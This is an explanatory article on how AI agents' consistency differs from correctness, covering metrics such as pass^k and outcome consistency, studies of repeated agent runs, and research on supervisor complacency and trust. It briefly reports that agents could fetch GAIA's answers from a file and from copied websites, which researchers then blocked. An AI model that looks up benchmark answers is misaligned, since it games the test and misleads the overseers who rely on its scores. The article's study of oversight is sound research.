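# Consistency versus correctness: how predictable behaviour can mislead the people who oversee AI agents

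## What is the difference between consistent and correct?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things like search documents, run commands, edit files or send messages. Consistency is how similar an agent's actions or results are when it attempts the same task repeatedly. Correctness is whether the result does what the task required, judged by a standard outside the agent. The difference matters most to an agent's supervisor, the person responsible for noticing and stopping its errors. A supervisor can often tell quickly whether an agent is behaving as it usually does, but checking whether it is right can take nearly as long as doing the work.

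A bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows that an agent can be consistent without being correct. Adding a certain kind of array to one of the library's tables silently changed the array's type. The correct fix is a four-line change that removes the conversion. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran an agent using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on this bug report five times, with a fresh copy of the code each time. Each run took 30 to 50 steps and produced a plausible patch, but all five patches kept the old behaviour and added a warning about it, and none passed the project's tests. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs, in only seven steps.

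A run is one complete attempt at a task, and repeated runs start from the same input and state. Tasks like this one, where repeated runs agree with one another but are wrong, are *consistent-wrong*. Across the seven tasks on which Claude failed this way, Mehta found that the patches shared rather little text from run to run but were close in meaning, so the same misreading of the bug report recurred.

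The patches were also silent failures, meaning wrong results with no error message, failed test or other outward sign that they are wrong. Tests did expose them in Mehta's study, but only because the benchmark came with tests for each bug. A team that puts an agent to work on a new bug rarely has a trustworthy test for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a silent defect as one that passes the available checks and that a programmer can find only by reading the code, reasoning about it or writing a targeted test.

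### Four combinations

Consistency and correctness can vary separately, and everyday life supplies examples of every combination.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | A kitchen scale shows 500 grams every time someone puts a 500-gram weight on it. | A thermometer always reads two degrees high. |
| **Inconsistent** | A taxi driver takes a different road each morning and always reaches the station on time. | A clock with a failing battery loses five minutes one day and forty the next. |

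The thermometer's owner can read it a hundred times without discovering that it is off by two degrees. To find the error, they have to compare it with a second thermometer. The clock is just as wrong, but anyone who looks at it twice has a reason to distrust it.

The taxi driver's routes are inconsistent, but the arrivals are as consistent as the kitchen scale's readings. Similarly, Claude was correct most often of the four models in Mehta's study, but its patches were the least similar from run to run. Calling an agent consistent is therefore incomplete without specifying whether its actions or its results are alike. The cells also describe only the ends of two scales, so an agent that gets a task right on three runs out of five fits in none of them.

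*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) describes a biology test in which three models were equally consistent but differed widely in correctness. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received the same table of statistics on gene activity and had to pick the top 20 genes from a borderline group. Over ten repeats, each model gave the same answer every time. Riasat then compared the answers with the output of DESeq2, a standard statistical program, scoring the overlap as the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored zero. Each answer was a single response to a prompt, without tools, and the reference was one program's output on one dataset, which Riasat treats as a baseline and not as biological truth. Still, a biologist who saw only the ten repeats would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

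Consistency in this sense covers only exact repeats. Riasat also tried two wordings of a ranking request, one stressing statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Although Gemini's lists were steady under one wording, the lists for the two wordings had almost nothing in common, with an overlap of 0.08.

### Older names for the distinction

Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished reliability from validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same person much the same score each time, and valid if the score reflects what the tester wants to know. Measuring heads with a tape, for example, would be a very reliable but useless test of intelligence. Mehta applies these terms to agents and describes the two properties as independent, which is slightly too strong. In classical test theory, random error weakens the correlation between a test's scores and anything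 else, so a test's correlation with what it should predict cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can reach a correlation of 0.7 at most. Low validity puts no such limit on reliability, so a perfectly reliable test may have no validity at all.

If a question has one right answer and an agent gives different answers in two runs, at least one answer is wrong, and a supervisor can tell this without knowing the right answer. If the answers agree, both may be right or both may be wrong.

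Statisticians put the same point as an equation. Take many readings of a known temperature. The bias is the gap between the average reading and the truth, the variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average, and

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The thermometer that always reads two degrees high has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0, for an error of 4. Another thermometer reads two degrees high half the time and two degrees low the other half. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 4, so its error is also 4. However, averaging many readings brings the second thermometer's error close to zero, while the first's stays at 4.

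*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to language models and agents. The randomness traditionally comes from retraining a model on different data, but the paper keeps one trained model fixed and repeats the task, which is much closer to a supervisor's situation. On a multiple-choice question, bias is then the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to scatter among the options. The paper also computes the share of total error that comes from variance. A share of 1 means that every error is inconsistent, while a share of 0 means that the model never departs from its average behaviour, so any mistake it makes is the same each time. The Astropy patches belong near zero, so rerunning the agent as a double check would have produced another patch with the same flaw.

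### Three meanings of "reliability"

The word "reliability" causes much confusion because different fields define it differently. In measurement theory it means repeatability, as above. In research on automation it usually means the success rate, so an alarm that catches 90 faults in 100 is 90 per cent reliable. The agent on the Astropy bug was highly reliable in the first sense but had zero reliability in the second.

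Recent work on AI agents uses "reliability" to cover several properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety, meaning a limit on how much harm a failure does. It scores these separately from accuracy, so an agent with low accuracy can in principle be reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, and adds the ability to recover from failure and to remain under control. It counts a right answer based on unsound reasoning as a failure, and counts an agent as successful if it stops and refers a doubtful case to a person.

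From here on, *consistency* means how alike an agent's repeated runs are, whether right or wrong, and *success rate* means the share of runs or tasks that are correct. Rabanser and colleagues use *predictability* to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. Here it has its more ordinary meaning, which is how well a supervisor can tell in advance what the agent will do.

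### What looks steady to a supervisor

A supervisor who calls an agent steady may mean that it takes the same actions each time it is given the same task. Mehta and Riasat measured this kind of consistency, but supervisors seldom see it, because few people pay for five runs of a job when one seems to have worked.

Supervisors see output that looks equally polished from task to task. The code is tidy, the summary is fluent and the report has all its headings, whether or not the content is sound. Dissanayake and colleagues note that flawed output often looks complete and plausible, which leaves the supervisor little basis for judging it.

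Supervisors may also use "consistent" to mean that an agent's success rate holds steady over time. An agent that has got 98 or 99 of every hundred tasks right for six months is consistent in this sense, even if it would solve any one of those tasks differently on a second attempt. But any failure that nobody noticed is counted as a success, so the record is only as reliable as the checking behind it.

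An agent can be consistent in one way but not in another. For example, its output may stay equally polished while its success rate collapses on an unfamiliar kind of task. Evidence of one kind of consistency therefore does not automatically apply to another. This matters for the research on supervisors because the classic experiments on automation varied the success rate over time and did not test whether a machine would give the same output for the same input.

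### Watching, checking and trusting

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. They distinguish it from alertness, a general readiness to respond that has no particular target, and from sustained attention, which requires heavier and more continuous processing. Driving down an empty highway calls for vigilance, while driving in city traffic at rush hour calls for sustained attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, see less need for new definitions and use the dictionary's "alertly watchful". For someone supervising agents, both accounts describe roughly the same task, which is to pay sustained attention, in the everyday sense, to infrequent and unpredictable signs of failure. Hemmerich and colleagues also caution that vigilance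 is a state of mind that researchers infer from behaviour. A supervisor who misses a failure may have been inattentive, or may have been looking closely at something very difficult to see.

Automation complacency is a narrower idea. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), gave it a working definition with three parts:

1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
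2. The person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate.
3. The shortfall has an observable effect on performance, usually a missed malfunction.

Someone who rarely checks an excellent system may be acting sensibly. Calling that person complacent is justified only if there is a defensible standard for how much checking the system's failures warrant.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's suggestions over other evidence, even evidence that contradicts them. It is a bias in people, unrelated to the statistical bias of the thermometer. It overlaps with complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as closely related. With a coding agent, a complacent supervisor might approve a patch without opening it, whereas a supervisor subject to automation bias might open it, notice that it does not do what the bug report asks, and approve it anyway because the agent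 wrote in its summary that the bug is gone.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how far the system deserves it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes calibration in terms of trust, which is an attitude, and distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour. A hurried supervisor, for example, may rely on an agent without trusting it much. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. The paper adds that trust can be more or less specific. If an agent is excellent at small repairs and poor at database changes, a single level of trust that fits its average performance will be too high for database changes.

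Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust depends at first on predictability, the degree to which one person can anticipate another's behaviour. They also list predictability among the things that lead people to trust a machine. Predictable behaviour need not be correct, so an agent could earn people's trust by being wrong in ways they have come to expect.

The Astropy patches are enough to establish that consistency does not guarantee correctness, because one counterexample is sufficient. They don't show how well consistency predicts correctness in ordinary cases, or how often it misleads. The claim that consistency makes supervisors less watchful is easily confused with this one, but it is about people, and no number of agent runs can settle it. Riasat writes that fluent reasoning and apparent consistency can encourage trust, and Mehta that consistency without a test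 of correctness produces false confidence, but neither study tested how people respond to the output. As far as those experiments show, supervisors might check steady agents as closely as erratic ones. They might also relax with an agent that is nearly always right, and lose very little until it made a mistake.

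## How is an agent's consistency measured?

Researchers measure an agent's consistency by running it several times on the same task and comparing whether each run succeeded, which actions the agent took, or how much time and money it used. Two published figures for "consistency" may therefore describe different properties.

### Why the same task produces different runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token.

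An agent's runs can differ even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them identical. Rabanser and colleagues used it wherever a model allowed this, and the runs still differed. They attribute the remaining variation to the arithmetic and the servers. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model's calculations contain vast numbers of such additions. Servers also process many customers' requests together, and both the size of the batch and the way the chip schedules its work can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can determine which token the model produces when two are almost equally probable.

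A changed word that might not matter in a single answer can matter a great deal for an agent, because everything the agent writes and every result from a tool becomes part of the input to its next step. Suppose an agent looking for a company's travel budget searches for "travel budget" in one run and "travel expenses" in another. The searches return different documents, so the agent reads different figures and every later step starts from different information. Longer tasks also give runs more chances to diverge. If each step had a 2 per cent chance of departing from an earlier run, a 40-step run would have a 55 per cent chance of departing from it somewhere.

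Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that pairs of runs first separated at one of the first two steps in 60 per cent of cases. This is less striking because even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which left few later steps at which runs could separate.

### Counting successes

The simplest measures use only the success or failure of each run. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

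pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can generate ten programs and keep whichever one passes the tests. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which matters more when every run affects a real customer. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a pass@8 of almost exactly 1 but a pass^8 of 0.43.

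*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a company's written rules, and uses tools to look up or change orders and bookings. When the conversation ends, the test compares the company's database with the state it should be in. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent. Those scores are now out of date, but the measure is still used. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools over many steps, reports pass^k for τ-bench and for a later variant with a wider range of customer behaviour.

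Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate these quantities from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n,

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three out of five runs at a task, the runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of the pairs and both fail in one, so the estimates are 0.3 for pass^2 and 0.9 for pass@2. Researchers then average these estimates over all tasks in the benchmark.

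### Outcome consistency

Neither of those measures separates consistency from success. Rabanser and colleagues therefore define *outcome consistency*, which depends only on whether repeated runs have the same outcome. For a result that is either a success or a failure, the variance is p(1 − p). It is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, and its value there is 0.25. Dividing a task's variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Averaging over tasks gives the score:

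outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed. The score is twice the chance that two runs of the task have the same outcome, minus 1.

Three imaginary agents attempt a set of tasks. Agent A has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on each task. Agent B always succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent C always fails.

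| | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| **Agent B** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Agent C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A benchmark that ran each task once would rank A and B as equals, even though B's user can learn which tasks not to give it, while A's user can never count on it for any task. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that developers can debug or isolate a fixed set of failures, but not failures that change from run to run.

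The difference remains when an agent is nearly always right. An agent with a 97 per cent chance of success on every task would succeed in all five of five runs on only about 86 per cent of tasks. If its failures all fell on the same 3 per cent of tasks, its score would stay at 97 per cent. A drop under repetition therefore suggests that the agent fails the same task on some runs but not others, provided the task is identical each time. If the wording changed between runs, the drop could instead reflect sensitivity to wording.

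Agent C fails every run and scores 1 for outcome consistency, the same as Agent B and an agent that always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate. Agent C would score 1 even if it gave a different wrong answer every time, because the formula counts only whether each run succeeded. Agent C scores zero on pass^8, but that measure is ambiguous too, since a value of 0.6 could come from Agent B or from an agent that succeeds about 94 per cent of the time on every task.

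The number of runs also affects the score. With only five runs per task, Agent A would score 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, because some tasks would show four or five successes by chance, which would increase the measured consistency. In general, using five runs raises the expected score by a fifth of its distance from 1, so an agent that in effect tossed a coin on every task would still score about 0.2.

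The formula above corrects a mistake in an earlier version, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study. The preprint used an estimate meant for inferring the variance of a whole population from a small sample. For pass-or-fail results this estimate was always too large, so any task without a unanimous outcome got a negative score, which the software then rounded up to zero. Four successes in five runs and three in five therefore both scored zero, whereas under the corrected formula they score 0.36 and 0.04. The preprint's outcome consistency figures are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

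### Comparing actions and costs

Two successful runs may reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues call the similarity of the routes *trajectory consistency* and measure it in two ways.

The first compares how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order. If P and Q are the proportions of searches, file edits and other actions in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, the difference between the runs is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

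JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the types of action. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

The second way also considers the order of actions. For each pair of runs, it takes the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, and divides that number by the length of the longer list. The score is again 1 minus the average of this fraction over all pairs of runs. Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests. The mix of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one four-action list into the other takes two substitutions, so the second score is 0.5.

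*Resource consistency* concerns what a run uses up, such as money, time, calls to the model and the number of steps. For each resource, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, and

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

The exponential turns a CV of zero into a score of 1 and a very large CV into a score near zero. Suppose five runs take 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 steps, the same range as Claude's runs on the Astropy bug. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation about 7, so the CV is 0.18 and the score for steps alone is 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an analyst's agent that might make 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request. Both answers could be right, but nobody could budget for runs that vary this much.

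### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that most people could answer with patience but that require web browsing, reading files or running code. The other was 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The team excluded the remaining 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys.

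Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability; error severity is scored separately. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Among the score's components, agents' estimates of their own success rates improved noticeably, but consistency did not.

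The tracker has a page for each model's results on the airline tasks. The following figures come from three of these pages: Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
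| **Outcome consistency** | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| **Same mix of actions** | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| **Same order of actions** | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| **Resource consistency** | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The success rate almost quadruples from the first column to the last, while outcome consistency rises by 0.07. Most of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency still partly depends on it. An agent that succeeds in 90 or 10 per cent of its runs cannot score below 0.64, because only a few of its tasks can have a success rate near one half. An agent that succeeds in 50 per cent of its runs can score anything from 0 to 1. Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate equals GPT-5.5's success rate, so both have a minimum score of 0.35 and their scores are directly comparable. GPT-5.2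 has a minimum of 0.04, so its score of 0.80 depends much less on its success rate.

The same effect is stronger on GAIA. The least accurate agent in the GAIA ranking on Princeton's *Benchmark* page answers 12.9 per cent of the questions correctly and has an outcome consistency of 0.84. Three other agents have the same consistency, with success rates of 68.5, 73.3 and 79.2 per cent. At its success rate, the weak agent could not have scored below 0.55 for consistency.

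Surprisingly, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a problem. That may be right, particularly for the order of actions, but a small model that fails most tasks also gets a high outcome consistency score from its failures alone. The team offers the same explanation for why some models become more consistent as GAIA's questions get harder.

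Agents repeated the mix of their actions more consistently than the order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". On GAIA, scores for the mix ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 and scores for the order from 0.53 to 0.79, and every agent scored higher on the mix. Some gap is built into the measures, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. The size of the gap still matters in practice, because an auditor who expects an agent to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking needs the agent to take those steps in that order.

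Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.5's average score across outcome, trajectory and resource consistency is 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. In the airline tasks the agent has a short list of tools and a closed database, whereas in GAIA it uses the web. A supervisor who has seen an agent behave consistently on the first kind of task could not safely assume that it will be as consistent on the second.

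There are reasons for caution about these numbers. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give different results. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look steadier than they are at ordinary settings, and the reasoning models, which have no adjustable temperature, ran at their defaults. On τ-bench, some of the variation may come from the simulated customer rather than the agent. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file and from websites that had copied them, and blocked these routes for the final version. An agent that looks up the answers will be accurate and consistent on the benchmark, but neither will carry over to work where there are no answers to look up.

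### Same tools, different details

Princeton's measures cover only the type of action, such as sending an email, and ignore what the email says or who receives it. Yagubyan measured these details separately. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, making 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding a colleague's address and sending a message, booking a meeting, and adding up the value of the goods in a stockroom. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the model.

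To compare the order of tools, Yagubyan used essentially the same formula as Rabanser and colleagues. To compare the arguments, which are the details an agent passes to a tool, Yagubyan divided the number of details that two runs share at each step by the number of distinct details in the two runs combined. If two runs send an email to the same person with the same subject but different text, they share two of four distinct details, so the score is 0.5.

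The average score was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Part of this difference comes from the method, because two runs that call different tools at a given step score zero on arguments for that step. The comparison also requires an exact match, so "Alice" and "alice" count as different even when the tool treats them the same. The argument score is therefore lowered both by harmless differences in wording and by differences that could matter, such as a different meeting date.

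Vague instructions lowered both scores. On requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the order of tools scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 on clearly specified tasks, and the arguments scored 0.52, compared with 0.72. The study included only four vague tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop is plausible because a vague request has several reasonable interpretations.

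Yagubyan's score of 0.87 for tool order is high given Princeton's finding that order is hard to repeat, most likely because the tasks are shorter. A task that takes two or three tool calls has few possible orders, while a GAIA question may take dozens of actions. Newer technology does not explain the higher score, because Yagubyan's models are older than most of the leading models in Princeton's study.

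### What a supervisor can see

Measures based on success, such as pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency, require each run to be marked right or wrong. Researchers can do this because benchmarks come with answer keys or automatic checks. Supervisors usually don't have the right answer to check against, since they would seldom need the agent if they did.

Without an answer key, a supervisor can still compare an agent's answers with one another, as anyone could have done with Riasat's ten repeats of the gene list. This can reveal disagreement that outcome consistency misses. An agent that gives five different wrong answers has perfect outcome consistency because it fails every time, but anyone who read the answers would see that they disagree. The comparison works best for short answers such as a number or a name. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5 per cent of the agents' closing messages matched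 word for word, even when the tool calls behind them were identical, so a supervisor can learn little about what an agent did from differences in wording alone.

A supervisor can learn more from logs and bills, which show the tools an agent called, their order and arguments, the number of steps, the time and the cost. None of this requires knowing the right answer, but some published scores still do. Princeton's *Methodology* page compares trajectories only across successful runs, on the grounds that failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons, so someone must grade the runs first. Yagubyan compared all runs, successful or not, and a supervisor could do the same without grading them.

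Even these measures require several runs of the same task, which supervisors seldom have. Yagubyan proposes a method that avoids repeating every new task. A company would run the agent several times on each type of task in advance and record its usual sequence of tools. It would then compare the first two tool calls of each new run with that record and, if they differed, send the run to a person or try again. More consistent runs may be right more often, but the record only reflects the agent's usual behaviour, which can be wrong. If a company had built such a record from the five failed runs on the Astropy bug, each repeat of the mistake would have looked normal, and a run that fixed the bug with a different approach might have looked suspicious.

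## Does consistent behaviour show that an agent is right?

Consistent behaviour is usually some evidence that an agent is right, because agents tend to vary more on harder tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent repeats its mistakes, which differs widely between models and kinds of task.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) measured how consistency relates to accuracy on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer requires facts from two passages. The agent could search for titles, open a text and submit an answer. Mehta ran it ten times per question with each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. A question counted as consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they used four or more. Accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent on consistent questions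 and 41 to 65 per cent on inconsistent ones, depending on the model.

Difficulty explains part of this gap, since agents tend to answer easy questions both consistently and correctly. Mehta looked at the 132 questions that the four models together got right at least 80 per cent of the time. Among these, accuracy was still higher on questions where a model's runs matched, by 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5. The gap disappeared for Claude, which got more than 90 per cent of the easy questions right whether or not its runs matched. Consistency may still be useful to a supervisor who cannot tell which questions are hard, even where it reflects only difficulty.

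Repeating the task also worked better than asking the agent how sure it was. Mehta tested both methods on 100 questions and scored each by how often it would rank a randomly chosen failure as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5. Agreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models tested, while the agents' own confidence ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55.

Yagubyan found a similar gap on office tasks. When an agent used tools in a very similar order from run to run, 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent when the order was less similar. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it called every tool the task required. An agent that skips a required tool in some runs therefore lowers both its consistency and its success rate. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools did not predict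 failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign, but some of these differences could still be harmful even though the average correlation was weak.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an agent is right on 80 per cent of tasks, and a supervisor runs it several times on a new one. When the agent's answer is right, the other runs agree with it 70 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, they agree 35 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right, given that the runs agree, is

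P(right | agree) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.35) = 0.56 / 0.63 ≈ 0.89

If wrong answers also agree 70 per cent of the time, the calculation becomes 0.56 / 0.70. The chance that the answer is right stays at 0.8, so the supervisor learns nothing from the extra runs. If wrong answers agree more often than right ones, say 90 per cent of the time, agreement lowers the chance to 0.76.

The same rule is simpler to state in odds. Agreement multiplies the odds of being right by the rate at which right answers agree, divided by the rate at which wrong answers agree. In the first case this ratio is 2, so odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1.

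Mehta's HotpotQA figures let us estimate both rates for real agents. Three runs of Llama gave the same answer on 53.8 per cent of questions, and 87.2 per cent of those answers were right, so all three runs were right on 46.9 per cent of questions. A single run was right 73.6 per cent of the time. When one run was right, then, the other two gave the same answer 64 per cent of the time (46.9 divided by 73.6). The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and the equivalent one for wrong answers.

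| | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree | Right answers that agree | Wrong answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 64% | 26% |
| **GPT-5** | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 61% | 32% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 67% | 41% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 66% | 62% |

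GPT-5 is close to the first imaginary case and Gemini to the second. Gemini's wrong answers agreed almost as often as its right ones, so agreement between its answers was almost no evidence that they were right. Yet Gemini also had the widest accuracy gap between questions where its sequences of actions were consistent and those where they were not, scoring 45 points higher on the consistent ones. This is probably because it often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. A supervisor who compared only the answers would have missed this warning sign in the logs.

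### Filtering and voting

Agreement between runs can be used as a filter, which accepts an answer only if every run gives it, or as a vote, which selects the most common answer. Filtering on three runs raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of Mehta's four models and by about 1 point for Gemini. It required three times as many runs and left 35 to 46 per cent of questions unanswered. The filter also rejected about a third of the right answers.

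Voting on three runs produced an answer in nearly every case but added at most 2 points. Even with ten runs, voting added 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, while Gemini lost 0.4. In earlier research on models that answered in one go, without tools, voting had added 5 to 17 points.

How much a majority vote over three runs improves accuracy depends on how an agent's errors are spread. If each run has an independent chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), so an agent with an 80 per cent chance on every question would rise to 89.6 per cent. An agent that is always right on 80 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest would gain nothing, because all three runs would be wrong on the questions it misses. Mehta's agents were closer to this second kind. The suggested reason is that an agent that searches for the wrong person at an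 early step then reads the wrong documents and relies on them in every later step.

Voting has also brought small gains on coding tasks. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) tested consensus among parallel runs of GPT-5 on 500 bug reports and found a gain of 3.0 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Extra runs make a filter stricter. When Mehta required five runs to agree, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.2 per cent, but it answered only 48 per cent of the questions. No number of runs can filter out a mistake that the agent makes every time, so consistent-wrong questions limit the accuracy that the method can reach. They made up 5.5 to 10 per cent of all questions, depending on the model.

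### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Claude was the most consistent of the four models, and 61 per cent of its errors were consistent-wrong, compared with 25 per cent for Llama, the least consistent. Claude made fewer errors than Llama overall but more consistent-wrong ones, on about 20 questions compared with Llama's 11.

An agent can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose it gets one question right in seven runs out of ten and another in three out of ten. If it then always gives its more common answer to each question, it will be right on the first in all ten runs and wrong on the second in all ten. Its average accuracy is still 50 per cent, but its runs no longer disagree with each other, and that disagreement could have exposed its errors.

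Mehta produced something similar by changing only the temperature setting. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 on 20 questions cut the average number of different action sequences in five runs from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini. Accuracy stayed at 85 per cent for Claude and 75 per cent for Gemini.

Erratic errors may also be the first to decline as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes short factual questions and sampled 15 further answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the first, wrong answer. In larger models, other errors were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. That is almost true by definition,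 but detectors that read a model's internal activity also did worse on these errors than on others.

This trend may not hold everywhere. Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of their remaining error came from variation between attempts. Their tests required harder reasoning than short factual questions do, which may explain the difference.

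Hard questions also show that agreement can be real evidence even when the answer is wrong. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the four models together got them right less than 40 per cent of the time. Models were consistent on these questions in 61 cases, 52 of which were scored as wrong. About 30 per cent of the 52 were faults in matching answers, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 genuine errors in 61 cases.

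This is weaker evidence against consistency than it looks, because Mehta chose these questions for their low accuracy. Under more lenient matching, consistent answers to hard questions were still right more often than inconsistent ones, by 9 to 16 points. But if an agent is right on only a quarter of hard questions, and consistency doubles the odds that an answer is right, those odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, which gives a consistent answer a 40 per cent chance of being right.

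### Five runs, five wrong patches

The coding study that included the Astropy bug shows the problem on longer tasks. Mehta took ten tasks from each of five projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Agents built on four models each attempted every task five times, using a command line for up to 250 steps per attempt. Mehta recorded whether each run submitted a patch and whether the patch passed the project's tests.

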